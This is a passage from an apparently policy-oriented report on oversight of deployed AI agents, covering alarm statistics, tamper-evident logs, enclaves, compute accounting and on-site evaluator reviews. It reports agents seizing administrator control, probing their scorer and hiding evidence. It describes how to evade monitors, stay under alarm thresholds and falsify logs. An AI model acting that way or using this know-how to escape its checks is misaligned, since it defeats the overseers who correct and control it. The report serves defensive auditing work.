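A dashboard should plot confirmed harmful sessions by the date they happened, alongside the number of flags read that day. It should also show the monitor's catch rate on planted harmful acts, since the confirmed count can fall when the monitor gets worse as well as when agents get safer. Dividing the confirmed count by the share of flags read and by the catch rate gives an estimate of the total. For example, if reviewers read a random quarter of the flags and confirm two harmful sessions, and the catch rate is 80%, the estimate is 2 / (0.25 × 0.8) = 10 harmful sessions in the monitored traffic. A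 small chart of the raw flag count is also useful because it measures workload, and a one-day jump of 100 flags usually means something has changed in the monitor or the traffic.

Separate charts for different kinds of work can show changes that a combined chart misses. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a fall in quality confined to one topic in a stream of AI answers. A single test on the pooled stream never detected the fall, but separate tests for each topic did, at the same cost.

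### The cost of looking often

Every extra chart, and every extra look at a chart, adds another chance of a false alarm. A conventional test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. With 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Stricter thresholds delay false alarms but don't prevent them. Suppose the invented developer sounds an alarm whenever reviewers confirm 17 or more harmful sessions in a day, which is about three standard deviations above the normal average of 8. If the underlying rate doesn't change, a false alarm will occur on about 0.37% of days, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 74%. With ten such charts, at least one false alarm in a year would be close to certain.

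Li measured how often a common check on AI graders, the models that grade other models' answers, raises false alarms. The usual software compares the AI grader with human grades over a moving window and reruns a 5% test every time a new result arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. The tests are far from independent because they share most of their data, but there are so many of them that the chance of at least one false alarm is still high.

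Anyone who knows in advance how many checks they will run can divide the 5% allowed chance of a false alarm among them. Twenty checks at 0.25% each have at most a 5% chance of producing any false alarm. But a dashboard that runs for years has no fixed number of checks. The IIA advises internal auditors to choose a small number of tests tied to the main control objectives, which limits the number of charts but not the number of days they are checked.

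### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Another family of methods treats a test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. The gambler's wealth over time is a test martingale. If the claim is true, the wealth does not grow on average under any betting strategy, so a large increase is evidence against the claim.

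Jean Ville proved in 1939 how strong this evidence is. If the bets are fair or worse, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α times the starting stake is at most α. In symbols, for wealth W that starts at 1:

P(W reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the alarm sounds when a gambler who starts with one unit reaches 20. If the gambler could reach 20 more than one time in 20 and stop there, fair bets would return more than one unit on average, which is impossible. The 5% limit applies to the chance of ever raising a false alarm, so it covers all looks at the data together, including those somebody takes because yesterday's number seemed odd. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) likewise requires, in its definition of a valid monitor, that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stay below a fixed limit.

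In the example, the claim is that confirmed harmful sessions average no more than 8 a day. A simple bet that the average has doubled starts with a sum of money, which is doubled once for every session confirmed that day and then divided by 2,981. This divisor makes the bet fair because it is e⁸, rounded, which is the average of 2ᵏ when k is a Poisson count with an average of 8. The counts below are invented.

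| Day | Confirmed, nothing changed | Wealth | Confirmed, harm doubled | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.17 | 13 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.007 | 15 | 30 (alarm) |

The left-hand columns show that the gambler is nearly bankrupt after an ordinary month and would need weeks to recover once harm doubled. The remedy is to split the starting unit between many bets and open a new one each day, with a stake of 1/(k(k+1)) on day k. These stakes never add up to more than 1, so Ville's bound still holds. A bet that opens after a year starts with about 1/134,000 and grows roughly 22-fold on a typical day of doubled harm, so it reaches 20 in about five days. The simple daily threshold of 17 would usually react in two or three days, but it has a 74% chance of a false alarm each year, compared with at most 5% over the whole life of the betting test.

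The same reasoning gives a confidence sequence, a range for the true rate that narrows as data arrive. Each day the range contains every rate that the bets have not yet ruled out, and the chance that it ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%. A dashboard would show it as a shaded band around the estimate, and a regulator could check it at any time without weakening the 5% guarantee.

These guarantees depend on the claim being tested. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that the bound holds even when sessions are not independent, as long as the chance of a bad event in each session, given everything before it, stays below the reference rate. Agents that act together break that condition. About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and counting them as 700 events would make the wealth absurdly large overnight.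 Such an alarm would be correct but uninformative, so a developer should count incidents instead, and page somebody at once about any serious one without waiting for a statistical test.

An intelligent attacker can also stay below the alarm threshold. In the same paper, the number of extra bad events an attacker can cause without triggering the alarm grows roughly with the square root of the number of sessions, so four times as many sessions allow about twice as many extra events. Large numbers of harmful acts will eventually trigger the alarm, but a patient attacker who needs only a few may never do so.

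Researchers began applying these tests to deployed AI only recently. *WATCH* (2025) aims to adapt to mild changes in the data a system receives, detect harmful ones quickly and find their cause. *E-valuator* (2025) uses sequential tests on the programs that check AI agents' work. The method in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets an auditor choose each test case based on earlier results and stop at any point. This would suit evaluators inside a company who follow up on anything suspicious.

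Li's work is most relevant to monitors, because the invented developer's monitor is itself an AI model that may change without notice. At regular intervals, Li has the current AI grader rescore a fixed set of items that people have already graded. Changes to the product can't affect those items, so a change in their scores must come from the grader. When the grading model silently moved to a new version, the method attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs. When the grading instruction was made stricter, it was right in 110 of 120 runs. The invented developer could use a fixed set of planted acts for the same purpose.

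These methods are still far from regulatory practice. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) noted in April that nobody had applied them to evidence used in governance. Li's tests used two collections of text and changes that were larger and cleaner than a slow shift in agents' behaviour would be.

### When nothing has happened

For the worst kinds of harm, the count will usually be zero, and zero needs an error margin too. If each session has a probability p of harm, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

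95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent checks find no cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n. If testers make 500 attempts to provoke a harmful act and see none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If the invented developer reads 1,000 random sessions in full and finds nothing, the bound is 0.3%, which would allow 3,000 harmful sessions among its million a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, it would need to read 300,000 sessions and find no cases. If the checks catch only a share c of harmful acts, the bound rises to 3/(cn).

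Unlike most simple rules, this one stays valid when the data are checked repeatedly, as long as the count of harmful sessions stays at zero. It is equivalent to a betting test in which the gambler bets everything on each session being harmless and loses it all at the first harmful one.

The 3/n bound applies only to the kind of session counted. Zero top-level alerts in at least 20 million of OpenAI's coding runs would put the rate of such alerts below about one in 7 million, but that bound would not have applied to the hacking tests behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic or may need conditions that its existing tests don't cover. It therefore has other AI agents search for them, changing the task after each attempt. Such a search can find a rare failure much sooner than waiting for one, but it doesn't estimate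 how often the failure would happen in ordinary use.

### When the number becomes a target

Once outsiders judge a developer by a number, its staff have reasons to improve the number as well as the safety behind it. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, and researchers have also found it in air-quality readings. The invented developer could halve its published count of harmful sessions in several ways without preventing any harm. It could raise the threshold until the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, or halve the rate per session by splitting long sessions in two. It could also tell reviewers to treat doubtful cases as harmless. If it published review times, reviewers could meet the target by closing flags after thirty seconds.

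None of this requires bad intentions. An engineer who raises the threshold because reviewers are exhausted is solving a real problem, and the harm figure improves as a side effect. A published figure should therefore come with the numbers that would reveal such changes, mainly the catch rate, the session definition and the share of flags that reviewers confirm. If confirmed cases and the catch rate both fall, the system may simply be missing more cases.

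A developer that knows the planted acts can game the catch rate by tuning its monitor to recognise them. An outside body could keep the acts secret or change them every month. Catch rates from different months would then no longer be comparable, since a drop from 80% to 70% might mean that the monitor got worse or that this month's acts were harder to spot.

Mixing published and hidden acts avoids most of that loss. Suppose an evaluator plants 400 acts a month, 200 from a fixed published set and 200 from a hidden set that changes. The fixed half shows the trend, and the gap between the halves shows how far the monitor has been tuned to the test. If the monitor catches 92% of the fixed acts and 78% of the hidden ones, the gap is about four standard errors, too large to be chance. The gap could still come from the hidden set being harder, so the evaluator should first try both sets on a monitor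 that has seen neither. Splitting the acts also makes the margin of error on each half about 40% wider than it would be on all 400.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) uses a similar comparison to check whether a model saw test questions during training, with clean and held-out questions as controls. It also warns against counting repeated attempts at one question as separate evidence, because this makes the sample look larger than it is. Forty planted acts repeated ten times each are closer to 40 observations than to 400.

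Hidden tests have other drawbacks. The public cannot check them, and a company could fairly object to a penalty based on a limit it was not allowed to see. Engineers cannot fix a weakness that nobody describes to them. The evaluator can ease all of these problems by publishing each hidden set a few months after using it. Engineers would then learn what their monitor missed, and outsiders could judge whether the acts were a reasonable test.

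## How to show that the records are complete and unaltered

Nearly every figure in a report on training, tests or agents comes from records that the developer keeps. If the log leaves out a thousand sessions, even a well-designed test will give the wrong rate of harm. Before relying on a log, an outsider needs to know whether anyone has changed it, whether its entries were true when written, and whether anything is missing. Cryptography is very good at detecting changes made after an entry is written, but it helps much less with false or missing entries, which usually come to light only through a second record that the developer's software did not write.

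### Detecting later changes

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, called a hash, that is usually 32 bytes long. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make two files with the same one. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose someone edits entry 400 in a log of 1,000. Its new hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 401, so to hide the change they have to rewrite every entry from 401 to the end. This changes the last hash, so anyone who kept a copy of the old one can detect the edit.

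Someone with full access to the database could recompute the whole chain of hashes, so the protection depends on keeping a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, lets operators do this. It also lets a company erase personal data without breaking the chain, because the chain covers fingerprints of the private contents, not the contents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's cloud service protects its logs in a similar way, but that outsiders then have to trust Amazon, which doesn't work if Amazon is a party to the dispute. The same problem arises when a developer logs its own agents.

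Checking a chain means reading all of it, which is slow for a billion entries. A Merkle tree is faster to check. Software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. In a log of eight entries, the operator can prove that entry 3 is in the log by supplying three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion entries (about 2³⁰) needs a proof of about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A similar proof of at most 31 hashes shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

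Secure websites already rely on such logs. A site proves its identity with a certificate from a certification authority. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built as Merkle trees. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have recorded it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the logs let site owners discover wrongly issued certificates but do not prevent them from being issued.

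They also warn that a dishonest log could show different versions to different readers. An AI developer could likewise give California one log and the European Commission another, and both logs would pass every check. The two regulators could catch this by comparing roots, which would take 32 bytes a day and reveal nothing about the logs' contents.

Public logs help only if someone checks them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. All twelve were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs itself and alerts its customers to wrongly issued certificates, but it did not notice these until outsiders reported them in September 2025. Its alerts did not cover certificates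 for numerical addresses, and they were so noisy that it had not switched them on for all of its own sites. It found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

### Logging outside the agent's reach

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, whether true or false. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a coding agent called aider. An agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, records the agent's runs. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's record and then made the harness falsify the record as it wrote it. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

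Careful reading caught only some of the altered records. Researchers changed 115 records in one place each. The best of three AI models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

A second log, kept by a separate program, worked much better. The program recorded activity at two points that a harness cannot avoid, its calls to the model and the processes and file changes on the machine. Software then compared the two records, counting anything found only in the second log as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a rewrite. Using rules fixed before the runs began, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

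It also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply in which a model asks for several tools, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs in that test were missing requests that the model had made.

The log has to cover both model calls and processes, because a harness can pass false information to the model as well as to the reader. In one experiment, a program changed failed test results into passes before they reached the model or the record, so the log of model calls contained the false passes. The log of processes showed the failures in all 11 runs where tests failed.

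These runs lasted at most seven minutes each, and logging hundreds of cooperating agents would be harder. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The second log must also be kept where the agents can't tamper with it. In June, agents at OpenAI took administrator control of a software store, so a log on a machine they could control might have been useless. In their strictest test, Dai and colleagues confined each run to a network whose only exit was the logging program. Such a log misses anything that leaves by another route, such as the address server that OpenAI's research model used in September.

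Finally, the developer must not be able to rewrite the second log unnoticed. Dai and colleagues compared their log with copies kept by the model's supplier, and all 708 calls matched. When a developer runs its own models, it is also the supplier, so this check proves little. The developer could instead send the log's latest root to an auditor every hour.

### Signed records from secure enclaves

Chips can also sign statements about the software they run. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains. Its signed statement is called an attestation, and it works as follows:

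1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it.
3. The outsider sends a random number, and the chip signs the hashes together with that number. This rules out an old statement.
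4. The outsider compares the hashes with those of software they have inspected, and sends data only if they match.

The last step works best if anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get an identical file. Otherwise the outsider knows the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to safety benchmarks. An auditor gets evidence that a particular program tested a particular model and produced a particular score, without the developer having to hand over the weights.

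OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call, and all but 71 seconds of that went on agreeing what to run. The trial therefore tested how two organisations could approve a joint computation, but it protected no real secrets.

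*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran unpublished prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with a single H100 chip. Google could not see the prompts, and AVERI could not see the weights.

AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. It accepted that some of Google's code was closed to inspection. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. The trial protected the prompts better than a contract would have, but an auditor who suspected Google of cheating would want stronger protection.

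Enclaves also have ordinary software faults. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 problems the security firm found in one such system, eight of them serious. In one case, the system loaded settings after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have made it run extra code without changing the fingerprint.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting in May, reports that current enclaves are not practical for the most powerful models because their weights take up several terabytes. Enclaves also give limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access, and a developer has physical access to its own data centres. The researchers at the meeting thought that current methods could already prove which version of a model is running. This would help with certificates that lapse after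 a material change, because an auditor could detect a replaced model without waiting for the developer to announce it.

### Finding what is missing

An attestation covers only what runs inside the enclave, not a second model running elsewhere. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that logs have the same limitation. For example, an agent might send three emails in March, each with a person's approval, or it might also send a fourth without approval and leave it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart from the log alone, however strong its signatures.

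An independent record can distinguish a complete log from one with missing entries. In Zhao's invented example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. The gateway's record also makes some claims easier to refute than to support. For example, one unapproved external email disproves the claim that a person approves every external email, but supporting it requires an auditor to match every delivery to an approval.

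Random sampling can reduce this work. Sampling entries from the agent's log and checking that the events happened tests whether the entries are true. To find missing entries, an auditor has to sample events from the outside record and look for each one in the log. If the log lacks 1% of the events, a random sample of 300 from the gateway has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing event. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in also started from an outside record when they looked in their transcripts for messages from the agents' board.

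### Accounting for the chips

If a developer leaves a training run off its register, no gateway will record it, but the run still needs chips, so compute accounting may reveal it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) introduced the term for estimating how much compute a cloud customer had used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, extend it to checking whether declared uses add up to the total compute used.

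Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and can explain 95% of them. The other 120,000 chip-hours equal 5,000 chips working around the clock. The time needed to hide a training run in that gap is:

days = R / (N × u × r × 86,400)

If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a developer with 100,000 chips and 5% of their computing capacity unexplained could hide a run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, in about 46 days. With 1% unexplained, the run would take about 230 days. The unexplained share has to shrink as the fleet grows, because a developer with a million chips and a 5% gap could finish the same run in under five days. A gap shows only the most a developer could have hidden, and it may have an innocent explanation.

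Measuring u is difficult because a chip's useful output varies from below 1% to around 90% of its peak speed, depending on the work and the set-up. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips that each have a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The run needs about 5.6 million chip-hours at 50% of peak speed and 6.9 million at 40%. If the auditor assumes 50% but an honest developer achieved 40%, about 1.4 million chip-hours will look suspicious. If the auditor accepts 40% but the developer achieved 50%, those chip-hours could hide a quarter of another such run. Baker and colleagues prefer the higher assumption and suggest helping honest developers to reach it.

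Chips also repeat some operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations in which the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. An auditor who counted only the declared operations would find a third of the work unexplained.

Electricity use gives a separate estimate of how much computing took place. Meters on each server can fairly easily show how many chip-hours were active. Converting power into operations is much harder, because a chip's efficiency depends on its speed, its cooling and the type of work. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, which is as large as the discrepancy an auditor of a big fleet would want to detect. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

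If the developer rents its chips, an auditor can check the developer's records against its cloud bills. Cloud companies usually charge by the chip-hour, so they have their own reason to count every hour. The auditor needs the invoices from every supplier, because a developer could split a model's training between suppliers. For data centres that the developer owns, the nearest equivalent is the electricity bill.

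These methods check the total, but the declared uses could also be false. To check those, an auditor can rerun random pieces of a declared job and compare the results. Repeated runs of the same model often differ slightly, for instance because chips may add the same numbers in a different order. A researcher at the AViD workshop presented a prototype that overcomes this for models in use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue signed receipts for each job, so that the receipts add up to the data centre's capacity.

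### Staff who know

Employees can report things that instruments don't record. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might know about an undeclared run, a false declaration or a disabled meter. They suggest that developers regularly send staff to an office controlled by the checking body, so that a visit doesn't single anyone out.

If 200 people knew about a hidden run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. With 20 people, it would be about 18%. Real decisions to report are not independent, because colleagues share loyalties and fears. A company intent on cheating would also choose its team carefully, and fewer people may need to know about a run as AI agents take over more research work. Programmes that encourage reporting need no new technology, but nobody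 knows how often they would succeed.

### Joining records from different systems

Comparing records works only if an auditor can tell which entries describe the same event. In Zhao's example, an approval server, the agent and the mail gateway each keep a log. For one email, all three logs show the same recipient and attachment fingerprint, so the auditor can confirm that a person approved exactly that message. For a second email, the agent's entry lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs, and the company lost the approval server's log for that hour while moving data. Zhao calls this case undecidable because the lost log may have contained an approval. Another email at the gateway came from an account that both people and the agent use, so nobody can tell whether the agent sent it.

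Such gaps are easy to prevent but often impossible to repair. Each action needs one identifier that every system copies, and each agent needs its own account. The approval should name the recipient and the file, because a click on "confirm" in a chat window does not show what the person was approving. A current draft of an internet standard for agents' identities lists the minimum fields for an audit record but leaves out details such as the recipient. International and European standards for AI logs were close to completion in September 2026.

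Cloud certification offers a model for a common evidence format. *EMERALD* (Banse, Fanta and colleagues, 2025) describes a European project that stores evidence from settings, program code, company documents and data in one linked structure. Each measurement has a standard description, so the same result can count towards several certification schemes. One measurement, for example, checks every five minutes whether connections use version 1.2 or later of an encryption protocol. The project also plans to record a hash of each piece of evidence, so that others can detect tampering without seeing the evidence.

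When the paper appeared, the project had only preliminary versions of its components and had not yet begun its pilots with cloud and financial companies. OSCAL, an existing American format for describing security controls, had not been widely adopted, especially in Europe. Formats from the software industry fit agents even less well. *NovaFabric* (2026) explains that these formats describe how a program is built as a sequence of steps, while an agent's work branches and differs from one run to the next.

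### What is usable now

| Method | Usable now | Still research |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chains and Merkle trees | Logs of any size, with the root held by an outsider | Routine use for everything agents do on a computer |
| A second log outside the harness | Short runs by single agents | Long runs by many agents working together |
| Secure enclaves | Tests of smaller models on one chip | The largest models, and protection from the machine's owner |
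| Compute accounting | Comparing chip-hours with the register and with invoices | Counting operations from power use, and signed receipts from chips |
| Whistleblower channels | Confidential reporting to an outside body | How often they would reveal a hidden run |
| Common evidence formats | Cloud settings and access rules | Agents' work across several companies |

*Right to History* (February 2026) noted that nobody had yet applied long-established public-log methods to agents' actions at the operating-system level. Developers can start collecting the evidence before the research is finished. For example, if someone records and keeps power readings now, better software may one day find hidden training runs in them.

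## Who sees the reports and who checks them on site

Even a complete and unaltered record protects people only if someone reads it and acts on it. Readers need different amounts of detail at different speeds, and details that help one reader could do harm if shared with others. An engineer deciding whether to stop an agent needs its exact commands within minutes. The public needs to know, some months later, how often such cases arise and how they end, but doesn't need the commands, which an attacker could copy.

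| Reader | Detail needed | Speed | Main harm from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Full transcripts, alerts and permissions | Minutes | The company's own agents learn what monitors miss |
| Board committee | Open incidents, missed deadlines, disputed decisions | The same day for serious cases, otherwise monthly | Frank papers become evidence in court |
| Outside evaluators | What safety staff see, plus private interviews | As soon as staff see it | Trade secrets reach rivals |
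| Government | Incidents, large training runs, other evidence on request | Hours if lives are at risk, otherwise quarterly | One office holds every developer's weaknesses |
| Public | Coverage, catch rates, halts, recommendations not yet adopted | Quarterly | Attackers learn of unrepaired flaws |

No rule sets most of these speeds. They follow from how quickly each reader could do something useful.

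Safety staff already have the records, so they mainly need them fast and in one place. The danger is that the company's AI agents can often read internal documents, so they should not be able to open the dashboard that describes them. In July, OpenAI's agents searched for information about how their scorer worked, and a list of the work that no monitor reads would have been at least as useful to them. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical, since AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

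A board committee doesn't have time to read transcripts. It needs to see the decisions that managers might prefer not to revisit, such as restarting a test soon after an incident or refusing a request for more reviewers. Quarterly meetings are too slow for serious incidents, which need a call the same day. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU Code requires signatories to report to the board, or an equivalent body, on how well they manage systemic risk. Brundage and colleagues would give boards and executives the full, unredacted audit report.

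Outside evaluators need nearly everything the safety staff see, because they are looking for what the staff missed, but they have usually had much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe evaluators with limited access to models, limited information and little time, and note that the EU Code asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might see into four kinds. Structural information (policies, organisation charts) and procedural information (descriptions of systems and controls) can establish that a rule exists. An evaluator needs operational information, such as interviews and incident records, and technical information, such as logs and code, to learn whether anybody follows the rule, and rivals would want the technical information most.

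Governments need less material, but they need staff who can understand it. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on websites for its users. The Center's experts found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An official without that expertise might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless. Attackers can combine flaws too, which is a reason not to publish lists of minor flaws before the developer repairs them.

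The public needs figures it can compare over time and an honest account of what is missing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided unpublished information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and let METR publish without their approval. In the report, METR judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start operating without people's knowledge or permission. The public version leaves out some of the supporting detail, and Charnock and colleagues note that it does not mark every omission.

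### A feed worth stealing

A yearly report is of limited use to a thief because most of it is out of date. A live feed of training runs and working agents would reveal when the next model will be ready, which work is unmonitored and which incidents are still open, giving an attacker much of what they need to plan an attack.

Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its internet-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues note that stolen credentials are among the most common ways into an organisation, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. Each new recipient of a feed gives attackers another place to steal it from. If five organisations receive it and each has an independent 5% chance of a breach in a given year,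 the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

A developer can reduce the damage by sending less. A regulator could receive daily totals and the latest hash of the log, while the transcripts stay on the developer's premises for officials or evaluators to read there. Gomez and colleagues also suggest access that expires and limits on how fast an account can retrieve data. Details of a weakness could wait until the developer has repaired it, but the report should still disclose that the weakness exists and how old it is. Otherwise a developer could keep a weakness out of its reports by never repairing it.

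### The proposal for embedded assessments

Reviewers who work on site avoid much of this risk, because the records don't have to leave the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al., September 2026) proposes that developers continuously host independent evaluators with the same access as employees who do comparable work, such as members of the internal risk team or senior alignment researchers. The evaluators would check at least three things: whether monitors catch harmful acts and staff respond in time, whether limits on agents hold when monitoring fails, and whether models behave as intended from training onwards.

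The evaluators would test live systems, question staff and read internal documents, because each source can expose errors in the others. For example, an engineer may say that a filter described in the written policy has been off since spring, and the evaluators can then test whether it is. The developer would grant further requests by default and would have to explain any refusal to the evaluators.

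Charnock and colleagues considered less demanding schedules. One-off reviews at the developer's discretion are easy to arrange, but developers may invite reviewers when they expect favourable findings. Fixed schedules give a company time to prepare, and reviews prompted by events depend on the company to report the event. Unannounced visits, which nuclear and food inspectors use, show ordinary conditions but are hard to organise when each visitor needs vetting and a secure laptop. Evaluators who are permanently on site could make spot checks without repeating those steps.

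The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, covering their findings, the evidence, the main uncertainties and any outstanding recommendations. The developer could correct errors and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any removal affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for declining the rest.

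Evaluators could raise a problem with an engineer the same afternoon instead of waiting for the quarterly report, and a named senior employee would answer for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues treat reports to government as a later step, for particularly serious cases where the other routes have failed, because they expect a duty to make such reports to be hard to agree on while the reviews are voluntary.

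The proposal does not define what counts as serious, which may be its largest gap. OpenAI's staff had an alert in June and judged that the test could continue, so the company and its evaluators could disagree about such a case. A contract could list triggers that need little judgement, such as an agent gaining administrator control of a shared system or a recommendation going unanswered for 30 days.

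### The reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the first trial, at Anthropic, one METR employee, David Rein, spent three weeks in early 2026 testing part of the company's monitoring and security for its own agents. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to internal systems and made staff available for questions. According to METR (2026), Rein found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic fixed some of them. One had left some agent activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day of METR identifying it.

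Rein, acting in place of an AI model, had disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. In its June progress report, METR (2026) said the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read Rein's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that models at the time would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion holds only as long as models have to plan in reasoning that monitors can read.

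The review also produced example records of covert attacks, the kind of planted acts needed to measure a catch rate. It did not test whether staff responded well to real alerts. Charnock and colleagues found no agreed procedure in METR's public account for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix something. Anthropic fixed the most urgent problem quickly, but the arrangement depended on goodwill.

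One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and their company laptops never left the building. The review was separate from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, though the two overlapped.

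The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and another could have let coding agents bypass restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. The 75% to 94% estimate of the monitors' coverage also came from this review. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review, and later told the researchers it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards. METR and Redwood have not checked those fixes.

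OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 93 days after the date to which the findings apply. Some delay was sensible because OpenAI needed time for repairs. The secrecy is harder to defend, because OpenAI could redact the summary and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the researchers explained that the pilot was not meant to give the public full transparency about the monitoring. They expect later reviews to be more open.

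Reviewers in both trials found faults that the companies had missed, which is good evidence that outsiders with inside access are useful. Neither trial tested continuous review. The Anthropic trial took about three person-weeks and the OpenAI trial about six, and the reviewers in each described a system that was changing as they worked.

### The pledges by Amodei and Altman

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company was committing to give outside evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. He also wanted them to be able to publish key findings without editorial control by the company. Within days OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

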